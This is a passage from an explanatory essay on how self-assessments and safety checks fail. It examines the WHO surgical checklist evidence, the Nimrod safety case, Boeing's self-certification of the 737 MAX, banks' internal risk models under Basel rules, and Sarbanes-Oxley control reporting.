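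Urbach thinks the early studies overestimated the checklist's effect. He and his colleagues argue that the reported halving of deaths was larger than the combined effect of all the steps on the list, and that Canadian hospitals had required several of them for years. It is also easy to mistake other changes for the effect of a new procedure in a simple before-and-after study. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), a published debate with Haynes and Gawande, Urbach and Dimick add that deaths from surgery were falling anyway.

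Their other main objection is that the results depend on which patients researchers count. Teams tend to skip the list in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. If a hospital performs 80 routine operations with a 1 percent risk of death and 20 emergency operations with a 6 percent risk, the overall risk is 2 percent. If teams complete the list only for the routine cases, patients with a completed list die half as often as the average, even if the list does nothing. In a Dutch hospital, deaths did not fall significantly after the hospital introduced the list, but patients whose teams had completed it had less than half the odds of dying. This objection does not apply to the eight-hospital study, because Haynes and colleagues counted all eligible patients in the study rooms, whether or not their teams had completed the list.

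Urbach also complained that hardly any of his critics considered that the list might not work very well. His complaint is fair, because if people blame every disappointing result on teams not using the list, no result can count against it.

### Programmes that did more than issue a rule

Several hospitals that trained and supported their teams did better, as we would expect if poor use was the problem. Gawande cites a US Department of Veterans Affairs programme that combined the list with a day of team training. Deaths then fell by 18 percent across 74 hospitals compared with controls. The fall began after three months and continued for a year.

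In Scotland, local champions promoted the checklist at every hospital over several years. Death rates had been flat for three years, and Haynes and Gawande report that they then fell by 39 percent. Patients who had no operation saw no such improvement, so better hospital care in general probably doesn't explain the fall. But Scotland's programme covered more than the checklist, as did the one for veterans, so neither result shows how much the checklist contributed by itself.

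South Carolina offered coaching and team training to any hospital that wanted them. Deaths fell by 22 percent at the hospitals that finished the programme, but there was no effect across the state as a whole. The hospitals that volunteered and finished might have improved anyway, which Haynes and Gawande do not dispute. Organised programmes do not always work, either. Michigan ran one for surgery, also built around a checklist, and *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery*, by Roybal, Tsao and colleagues, reports that it improved neither complications nor deaths.

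A randomised trial would best settle the matter, but Urbach and Dimick knew of only one, from two hospitals in Norway. Groups of patients there began to receive the checklist at different times, in random order, so that those still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent and deaths from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, though the fall in deaths could have been due to chance. The researchers also left out patients whose teams had not complied with the checklist, which risks the same bias as in the Dutch hospital. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a later review of 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, included no randomised trial.

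Both sides are probably partly right. The halving of deaths looks too large to expect elsewhere, and a smaller benefit for teams that really use the list is plausible but unproven. Even Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep the list, because it improves teamwork. The evidence against the hospitals' reports is much firmer, because it comes from watching operations and does not depend on whether the list saves lives.

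### Michigan's intensive care units

Michigan had more success with a different checklist. Peter Pronovost, an intensive care specialist, wanted to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. His programme covered 108 intensive care units. Three months after it began, at least half of the units had no infections, and within 18 months the average rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use.

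The checklist was one part of the programme. Staff received training and a cart with all the supplies they needed. They stopped colleagues who broke the rules, except in emergencies, and discussed each day whether any catheter could be removed. A hospital could join only if its chief executive signed a letter promising to meet the team regularly. Leape recalls five months of training and data collection before the work began.

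The Michigan teams also received regular figures on infections, so a unit that only ticked boxes would still have seen infections in its own results. Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they completed the form, and a hospital could score 100 percent on that without changing anything.

England later copied the programme under the name Matching Michigan. Infections fell there too, but no faster after units received the training, so the improvement was probably due in large part to a wider decline in hospital infections. Michigan had no comparison group, and some of the fall credited to its programme may have happened anyway.

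## How did the Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX pass their safety assessments?

An assessment can involve far more work than a checklist and still miss the danger. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, took nearly four years to write, and 18 months later one of the planes caught fire in flight. In the United States, Boeing's own employees approved most of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner. Two of the planes crashed within two years of the model's first passenger flight.

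### Fuel and a hot pipe

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan when its crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. The plane exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

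The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the causes. In a speech about his findings, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) traced the hazard to poor design and modifications from the 1960s onwards. A hot-air pipe at about 400 degrees ran through the bottom of the fuselage, in the same compartment as some fuel-pipe joints. Fuel that leaked from a joint or escaped during mid-air refuelling could ignite when it touched the pipe. Army Technology reported that George Baber, an air commodore who had led the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, told the inquest that this layout was a "fundamental design flaw".

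Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to regard the leaks as normal. Management did not monitor trends in the leaks or analyse earlier failures of the hot-air ducts, according to a chapter of Haddon-Cave's report reproduced by UKMAMS OBA, an association of air force veterans.

### Four years of paperwork

The ministry's safety case was a chance to find the flaw. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases from 2001, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. The work cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

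*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) calls the work on the safety case "entirely outsourced", which overlooks the phase the ministry did itself. But the people who flew and repaired the Nimrods at their base, RAF Kinloss, had no part in the work, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

The ministry signed off the supposedly complete safety case during a slide presentation. BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had shown them to be under control, and 30 percent "unclassified". The hazard that destroyed XV230 was among those left unresolved. The safety case also did not address the lack of fire protection in the compartment where that hazard lay.

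Independent advice made little difference. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* describes an adviser who signed off BAE's reports, or approved their signing off, without reading them. In its 2009 *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems apologised and accepted responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. As Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains, this belief led staff to collect old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for gaps. Someone who is already sure that a plane is safe will see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork rather than a cause for alarm.

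The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were real evidence of safety, but much of that evidence came from when the aircraft were younger and under less strain. From the late 1990s the air force used its Nimrods heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and repeatedly postponed their retirement. Maintenance problems grew as the planes aged.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. This claim is stronger than most made in hindsight because the assessors had already listed the fatal hazard and only needed to deal with it. The open hazards and unread reports would still have been signs of an empty checklist even if the aircraft had landed safely.

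### What was wrong with other safety cases

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's full report, criticised military safety cases in general. His twelve complaints fall into four groups.

| Problem | Haddon-Cave's complaints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to use | Excessive length; obscure language; equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards; cost out of proportion to the risk | Long reports helped to justify invoices and had what he called a "thud factor" |
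| Written far from the aircraft | Routine outsourcing; too little input from crews and maintainers | Some consultants may never have seen the type of equipment they were assessing |
| Out of date | Reliance on old design documents; no allowance for ageing; neglect once complete | Authors assessed old aircraft "as designed", ignoring decades of wear |
| Written to reach a set conclusion | Compliance as the only aim; arguments for safety in place of a search for danger; audits of process only | Secretaries at consultancy firms had prepared some of the safety cases |

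The list has no figures on how common each fault was, but Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, had heard similar complaints about railways during his inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening in practice. Cullen began publishing his findings in 2001, the year BAE started work on the Nimrod.

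Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose research helped establish modern safety cases, had also described seven traps for people who write them. As Haddon-Cave summarises them, an "apologetic" safety case explains away an awkward fault because a redesign would be too expensive. Some writers aim to produce a document rather than a convincing argument, which Kelly considered the biggest trap. Some claim that every hazard is under control and refer readers to a log in which the situation is less clear. Some collect routine detail without making an argument, and some put the finished case on a shelf and forget it. A team may have people who can build a safety case but nobody who can challenge one. Finally, elaborate diagrams can make a weak argument look strong.

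The last trap concerns Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases. The author puts a claim such as "the aircraft is safe" at the top of a diagram and connects it to smaller claims and evidence below. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams that were yards long. He warned that an author who starts from the claim of safety may shape the argument to reach that conclusion.

He nevertheless called safety cases invaluable and wanted the ministry to keep them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", because they were meant to manage risk, not to assume safety. The armed forces or their regulator would write them in-house, with a major role for crews and maintainers. Each type of aircraft would have one short document in plain language, backed by a single register of risks, and staff would update it for as long as the aircraft flew.

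*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement that December, noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority. The independent authority matters because writing risk cases in-house supplies the missing knowledge but doesn't ensure that anyone challenges them. Crews know more about their aircraft than consultants do, but they too can come to see a fuel leak as normal.

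### Do safety cases work at all?

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, made a more basic objection in a 2011 paper. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount the rest, a habit known as confirmation bias. If she is right, a safety case could do harm even when conscientious people write it, because the task itself encourages this bias. Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

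Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who had helped develop the offshore safety-case systems in Britain and Australia, reviewed her paper in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He objected that she gave no source for the claim about accident rates, and cited British figures that he said did not support it. But those figures begin in the late 1990s, several years after Britain introduced offshore safety cases, so they cannot show whether safety cases made accidents more or less common.

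Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, but he thinks the remedy is a capable regulator that rigorously challenges each safety case. He thinks Leveson neglected this and relied too heavily on the Nimrod, a badly flawed example. He also cites a 2003 research review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases had improved the way companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. However, the review was about perceived benefits, and people who have spent months on a safety case may overestimate its value.

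Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. They note that the main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews about people's own experience. Better evidence is hard to get because companies rarely share safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without.

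Habli and colleagues dismiss some objections, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they consider confirmation bias a credible concern. They add that most other safety activities are equally unproven. A safety case is therefore best compared with whatever else the same money could buy, such as compliance with detailed technical rules. Nobody has made that comparison properly, though researchers have already drawn up safety-case templates for machine-learning systems.

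The dispute is partly about what a safety case is for. If its main benefit is helping engineers understand their own system, a ministry that pays a contractor to write one loses most of that benefit. If it is meant to persuade a regulator, its value depends largely on whether anyone at the regulator reads it critically. The Nimrod's safety case neither helped engineers understand the aircraft nor served to persuade a regulator.

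### How Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, must approve every new aircraft model before airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years it has used delegated certification, in which some of a manufacturer's own employees check and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegates because these employees know the product well and it has too few engineers to do everything itself.

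The FAA used to appoint these representatives individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. A programme created in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009 let experienced manufacturers appoint and manage them instead. Boeing had about 1,500, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA office that oversaw them had between 42 and 45 staff, only about 24 of them engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 representatives.

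Boeing managers also stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. This spared the specialists a stream of questions, but they also heard fewer concerns. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check no longer existed.

Democratic staff wrote the House report and were openly angry at Boeing. But they had some 600,000 pages of records, and official reviews support their main criticisms of the FAA. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA's office might not have had enough engineers for the work. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), the transport department's inspector general also found the FAA's procedures inadequate.

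### The software that pushed the nose down

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move part of the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly during normal flight.

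This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 with 189 people on board. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it. In March 2019 it also pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people. The crashes had other causes too, including a gap in Lion Air's maintenance log. On the previous day's flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had worked out how to stop the same fault, but the captain did not record the remedy.

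MCAS was the sort of new, safety-critical feature that the FAA was supposed to examine itself. The agency initially kept control of safety documents that covered MCAS, but later delegated that control to Boeing. Boeing's records show that its representatives then passed little on to the FAA.

In 2013, staff at a Boeing meeting worried that if they presented MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact." They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing approved. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the committee replied that, according to the meeting record, they had agreed to keep it only for internal use.

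In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more power over the aircraft. Boeing did not update the relevant certification plans or tell the FAA office that oversaw its work, which learned of the change only after the first crash. Some FAA test pilots knew because they took part in the tests, but they did not tell other offices. Around the time of the redesign, an FAA group responsible for pilot training let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual, unaware that the software was becoming more powerful.

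That June, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the plane, another representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments and decided there was "no real requirement violation". Nobody told the FAA about the concern.

The most serious omission was a simulator test in which one of Boeing's pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not reconsider how quickly it expected airline pilots to react, as it should have. Several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test between 2015 and 2018 and did not report it, because no rule specifically required them to.

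Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. Directors at Mid Staffordshire had a similar defence, since they could claim to meet a standard by having a process, whether or not it worked. The representatives at Boeing asked whether a test result had to be reported, when the FAA needed to know whether the aircraft was dangerous.

### Pressure on the people who signed

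Boeing paid the FAA's representatives at the company, and they reported to Boeing managers. In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing surveyed them about pressure. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House report also states that the 39 percent had "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told investigators they had known about the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem.

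Almost three in ten survey respondents feared the consequences of reporting pressure, so Boeing could not assume that a lack of complaints meant a lack of pressure. The survey does not show that pressure caused anyone to approve MCAS or keep quiet about it. The Senate Commerce Committee found a similar conflict elsewhere in the industry, where one man tested General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf and was also responsible for preparing them to pass.

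Pressure was also a problem at the FAA. In a survey of its safety staff that ended in 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service believed that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply. But the committee also found cases in which senior FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables.

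### What the 96 percent figure measures

The inspector general, quoted in the House report, found that four US aircraft makers together approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. POGO's *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing* quotes an earlier finding, from 2015, that one manufacturer approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its aircraft. These official figures differ slightly from a widely repeated claim, found in the online encyclopedia entry *Organization Designation Authorization*, that the FAA let Boeing certify 96 percent of its own work by 2018.

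In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing (32 percent). By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 percent).

All these percentages are shares of tasks or decisions, not of risk. Delegating 94 percent of tasks could be a sensible use of the FAA's engineers if the agency kept the most dangerous 6 percent, but even a much lower percentage would have been too high if the delegated tasks included MCAS. The increase during the MAX project is more worrying than the total, because the FAA gave up tasks it had originally chosen to keep.

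### The reforms and Boeing's return to self-certification

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, can take control of safety-critical functions without a pilot's command. It also gives the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees may act as its representatives, and forbids managers to interfere with those representatives' work. These provisions respond to what went wrong with the MAX, when representatives knew of a danger but had no specific duty to report it.

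The Act also required an expert review of delegation. The experts made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) agrees with all of them. In January 2024, before that report came out, a fuselage panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air, and the FAA limited how many MAX jets Boeing could build each month.

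The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that an individual plane is safe to operate. It withdrew this power for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022, when it found problems with production quality. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) reported that its findings and Boeing's were comparable, and on 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the power for all its MAX and 787 planes. The FAA had meanwhile raised the monthly limit on MAX production from 38 to 47, according to the Associated Press report *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

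Alternating weeks of inspection with Boeing gave the FAA a useful test of the company's honesty and competence. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they would probably have found fewer faults in their weeks than the FAA did in its own. But this test was less demanding than a back-check, because the two sides examined different planes and Boeing knew when its own results would count. Comparing the findings also couldn't reveal faults that both sides missed.

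The test concerned airworthiness certificates, which cover finished planes, whereas the approval that failed in the MAX was the type certificate, through which the FAA approves a design. A MAX built exactly to its approved design in 2018 would still have had the dangerous version of MCAS. The Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* explains that Boeing works on both kinds of approval. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's general authority for three years.

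### Does aviation's safety record vindicate delegation?

The best argument for delegation is that flying became very safe while regulators relied on it. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines operated more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death. Over two decades, the death rate per passenger fell by 95 percent. Other countries' regulators delegate too. The FAA (2021) defended the practice by saying that it delegates functions that companies have shown they can perform.

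This record makes it hard to claim that delegation is generally reckless, but certification is only one of aviation's protections. A review committee set up by the Department of Transportation (2020) also listed training, inspections, data analysis and backup systems, and airlines learn from incidents that their staff report voluntarily. When so many safeguards overlap, one can deteriorate for years before anyone dies. The US figures also leave out both MAX crashes, because the airlines were foreign.

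The record also does not show that the newer form of delegation, in which Boeing managed the FAA's representatives, was as safe as the old one. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing the agency's staff warned that it was moving its engineers away from early checks of risky designs and relying on later audits, which they predicted would seldom find an unsafe feature. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but the inspector general had already found that the FAA's oversight often turned up paperwork errors rather than serious safety problems.

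More work by the regulator does not guarantee safety either. When Boeing put lithium batteries in the 787, the FAA recognised the risk of fire and set nine special conditions. Two batteries still burned or smoked in January 2013, and the FAA grounded the fleet.

The international panel wanted the FAA to be more directly involved in safety-critical areas. Manufacturers would still do the routine work. The FAA followed this approach with the MAX-7, a smaller version of the MAX. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, the safety assessments and how pilots would respond. It also required changes to the flight-control software and the engine anti-ice system. It approved the plane in August 2026, after almost a decade of review.

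## What happened when banks rated their own risks and companies vouched for their own controls?

Large banks estimate how likely their borrowers are to default, and regulators use those estimates to set how much shareholder money the bank must put at risk. A bank therefore has a more direct financial interest in its self-assessment than Boeing's engineers had in theirs. Its estimates are also easier to check, because researchers can compare them with later defaults and losses.

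### How an estimate becomes a capital requirement

A bank lends mostly borrowed money, much of it from depositors. The rest, its capital, comes from shareholders and absorbs losses first. A bank that funds €100 million of loans with €8 million of capital can lose €8 million before its depositors and other lenders are at risk. Governments often rescue failing banks, so shareholders don't bear the full cost of a failure and may prefer less capital than is safe for everyone else. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

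The Basel Committee, where national regulators agree on common standards, issued its first capital rules in 1988. The rules gave every loan a fixed risk weight (100 percent for a loan to a company) and required banks to hold capital worth 8 percent of the weighted amount. A bank needed €800,000 of capital for a €10 million loan to a company, whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy.

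Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks calculate risk weights from their own estimates. A bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year and, in the advanced version, also how much the bank would lose in a default. A formula written by regulators converted these estimates into a risk weight. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and the bank had to have used it internally for at least three years.

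Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, work through the formula for a typical German company, with an estimated default probability of 0.38 percent. Applied to a €10 million loan without collateral, their figures give these requirements:

| Default probability reported | Risk weight (rounded) | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 65% | €519,000 |
| 0.49% | 73% | €585,000 |
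| 0.54% | 76% | €609,000 |
| Any, under the fixed rule | 100% | €800,000 |

A bank that reports a default probability of 0.38 percent when the true figure is 0.49 percent saves €66,000 of capital on this loan. The difference is one extra default a year among about 900 such borrowers, so nobody could detect it from a handful of loans. Under the formula, required capital also rises fastest at low probabilities, so a small understatement saves the most capital on the loans that look safest.

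### What German banks reported

German supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others still under the fixed rule. The bank estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the first group's estimates affected its capital requirements. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups of loans at the 45 German banks that adopted the models, using data on loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012.

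Banks' default estimates were too low in all five years where they affected capital, averaging 1.8 percent while between 2.1 and 3.0 percent of borrowers defaulted each year. The error was proportionally largest for the loans that banks rated safest, where the estimates averaged 0.06 percent and 0.53 percent actually defaulted. Where the estimates had no effect on capital, they matched actual defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high in later years.

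The borrowers in the two groups might have differed in ways the banks could not foresee. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, and compared the banks' risk estimates for the same company when only one bank's estimate affected its capital. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower.

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 percent more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans. This calculation is rough, and the period included a recession. But the recession cannot explain why the same banks' other estimates were accurate.

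The banks charged more interest on the loans whose risk they understated, so Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the risk. A bank with an honest but flawed model could also understate risk, because companies tend to borrow from whichever bank is most optimistic about them, and the bank would attract the borrowers it had misjudged. But such a bank would normally charge them less interest. Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from other records, however, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

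Banks understated risk more on loans made after the reform. They do not seem to have simply lowered their existing estimates when a portfolio moved to the new rules, which supervisors would probably have noticed. Estimates depend partly on judgements, such as how good a company's managers are, and the new rules gave banks a reason to leave out the unfavourable ones. Supervisors had hundreds of models to check, examined them one at a time and did not see the interest rates on the loans.

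### Different banks, same borrower

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked for a similar pattern in large American loans that several banks make together. They compared estimates from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013 with the median estimate for the same loan. One bank's default estimates averaged 25 percent below the median, and another's averaged 69 percent above it.

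Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its default estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the estimates of weakly and strongly capitalised banks differed by as much as one percentage point. The link was stronger for privately owned companies, where there is less public information to check a bank's estimate against.

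*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found wide disagreement among nine large American banks, but only a few set default probabilities consistently higher or lower than the others. Much of the disagreement may therefore be honest. The study compared banks with the median, which is not necessarily the right answer, so it does not show which banks were accurate. Some banks were still testing their models and did not yet use them to set capital.

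The German and American results also differ on where the problem is worst. In Germany it was most severe for the safest borrowers, while in the United States the link between low capital and low estimates was strongest for riskier ones. Both teams argue that their pattern is what we would expect from banks trying to save capital. They measured different things, so both could be right. But because the wish to save capital could explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence that it was the banks' motive.

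### Losses on the trading floor

Banks also estimate the risk of the securities they trade, and these estimates can be checked against actual losses much sooner. A common measure, value at risk, is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if a bank's estimates are accurate, its losses should exceed value at risk 0.63 times a quarter on average.

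*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses the public filings of 16 large banks in North America and Europe to show how often losses exceeded the limits the banks had estimated themselves. The estimates were too cautious in calm years and far too low during the financial crisis, when regulators most needed them. Losses exceeded the limits 0.09 times a quarter before the crisis, 1.52 times from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 times afterwards. The average for 2002 to 2013, 0.54 times a quarter, makes the estimates look accurate because it combines these periods.

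The crisis surprised almost everyone, so bad forecasts alone do not show that banks understated their risks. However, the surprises were concentrated at banks that had recently lost capital. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it exceeded its limit 1.17 more times in the next quarter, after accounting for lasting differences between banks and shocks that hit all of them at once. Taking more risk would not by itself produce this result, because an honest bank would raise its estimate to match.

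Regulators already penalized inaccurate estimates. A bank's capital requirement for trading was three times its value at risk, and the multiplier rose in steps from the fifth day in a year when losses exceeded the estimate, reaching four on the tenth. Even the maximum multiplier only offset an understatement of 25 percent, and the bank kept whatever it had saved before the increase. A bank short of capital might accept the risk of a penalty, since understating its risk lowered its requirement immediately and it might never face the penalty if markets stayed calm.

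Banks that had just passed the threshold of five breaches had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues attribute this to incentives, because a bank past the threshold already faces much of the extra scrutiny and has less to lose from further breaches. They assume that the models used by banks just above the threshold were no worse than those used by banks just below it.

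All three studies have gaps, but each found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than their circumstances justified or than other banks reported. Ordinary mistakes would be unlikely to follow that pattern in three separate datasets. None of the studies shows fraud, and Behn and colleagues say explicitly that theirs is not about fraud.

### The output floor

Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank can gain from its own models. Under Basel III's output floor, the models cannot reduce a bank's capital requirement below 72.5 percent of what the standard rules would require, as *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* explains. Suppose all of a bank's loans were like the one in the table and the standard risk weight was 100 percent. The requirement could not fall below €580,000 per loan. Reporting a default probability of 0.38 instead of 0.49 percent would then reduce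 the requirement by €5,000 per loan, not €66,000.

The floor works without anyone having to prove that a model is wrong, which helps a supervisor who has hundreds of models to examine. It doesn't make estimates more accurate, and a bank whose requirement is well above the floor can still gain by understating its risks.

The main argument against the floor is that it can encourage banks to take more risk, the same problem that led regulators to adopt models. Under the 1988 rules, a loan to a risky company earned more interest than a loan to a safe one but needed no more capital, so banks had a reason to prefer risky borrowers. A bank at the floor has a similar incentive, since it can replace some safe loans with riskier ones without needing more capital. The floor also raises the cost of lending for a bank whose borrowers really are safe.

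German banks that adopted their own risk models lent more to companies they rated as safe, but those were the companies whose risk they understated most. Behn and colleagues found that banks had to hold much less capital against the new loans, even though these were at least as risky as loans under the fixed rule.

Some regulators think better models have made the floor less necessary. *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a deputy head of the French regulator wants to change it because supervisors' reviews and repairs have already dealt with the inconsistencies between banks. The three studies cannot settle this because their data end in 2013, before the European Central Bank's large review of bank models.

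The Basel Committee (2025) counted the floor as in effect in around 80 percent of its 27 member jurisdictions. Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply them from January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026).

US agencies proposed new capital rules in March 2026, but *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) describes the country as having rejected the output floor. This puts pressure on the European Union, which is phasing the floor in. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) put the increase in EU banks' risk-weighted assets at about 8 percent by 2033. At the basic 8 percent capital requirement, €500 billion of extra risk-weighted assets means €40 billion more capital. By November 2026, the options for reform included making the temporary exemptions permanent, which *Rewriting the output floor*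 (Walker, 2026) identified as the biggest cut available to the banks.

### Managers who assess their own controls

After accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and declare whether the controls are effective. These controls are procedures that prevent or catch errors in the accounts, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment can't also record it. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

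A company that has published wrong accounts must correct them in a restatement, which lets researchers check what it had earlier declared about its controls. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies whose errors were linked to weak controls. Only a minority had admitted the weaknesses while their accounts were wrong, and that share fell over time. Companies that needed to raise money from investors were less likely to admit them, much as the banks with the least capital reported the lowest risks.

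In a follow-up study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, as summarised by the American Accounting Association, 659 companies filed restatements between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported serious weaknesses in their controls beforehand, and another 314 acknowledged weaknesses only when they restated. So 30 percent of the 448 companies that ever admitted to weak controls had done so before the restatement.

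All of these companies had to correct their accounts, so the figure does not mean that 70 percent of all such declarations are false. Some managers may also have honestly missed a weakness. But investors needed the warning before the restatement, and most of these companies didn't give it.

The penalties may have discouraged honesty. After a restatement, companies that had admitted weaknesses in their controls were, if anything, more likely to face consequences than companies that had not. Rice and colleagues suggest that managers who have admitted a weakness find it hard to claim later that they did not know about it. A manager who expects this has a reason to declare the controls effective and hope that no error comes to light.

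Still, there is evidence that section 404 improved what companies tell investors. Kinney and Shepardson found in 2011 that the number of serious weaknesses small companies disclosed rose substantially once their managers had to assess the controls, so the assessments brought out problems that had been kept private. The finding does not show that the companies' accounts became more accurate.

Companies also report more weaknesses when a regulator draws attention to a particular problem. In the finance industry, the share of companies reporting ineffective controls rose from 9.5 percent in 2020 to 18.8 percent in 2021, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*. Regulators had issued new guidance on shell companies that raise money to buy a private business, and many of them had to restate their accounts. The guidance probably exposed weaknesses that earlier declarations had missed,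 since these companies' controls are unlikely to have become so much worse in a year. The English hospital regulator's detailed reviews seem to have exposed missed weaknesses in the same way.

### Voluntary supervision and Bear Stearns

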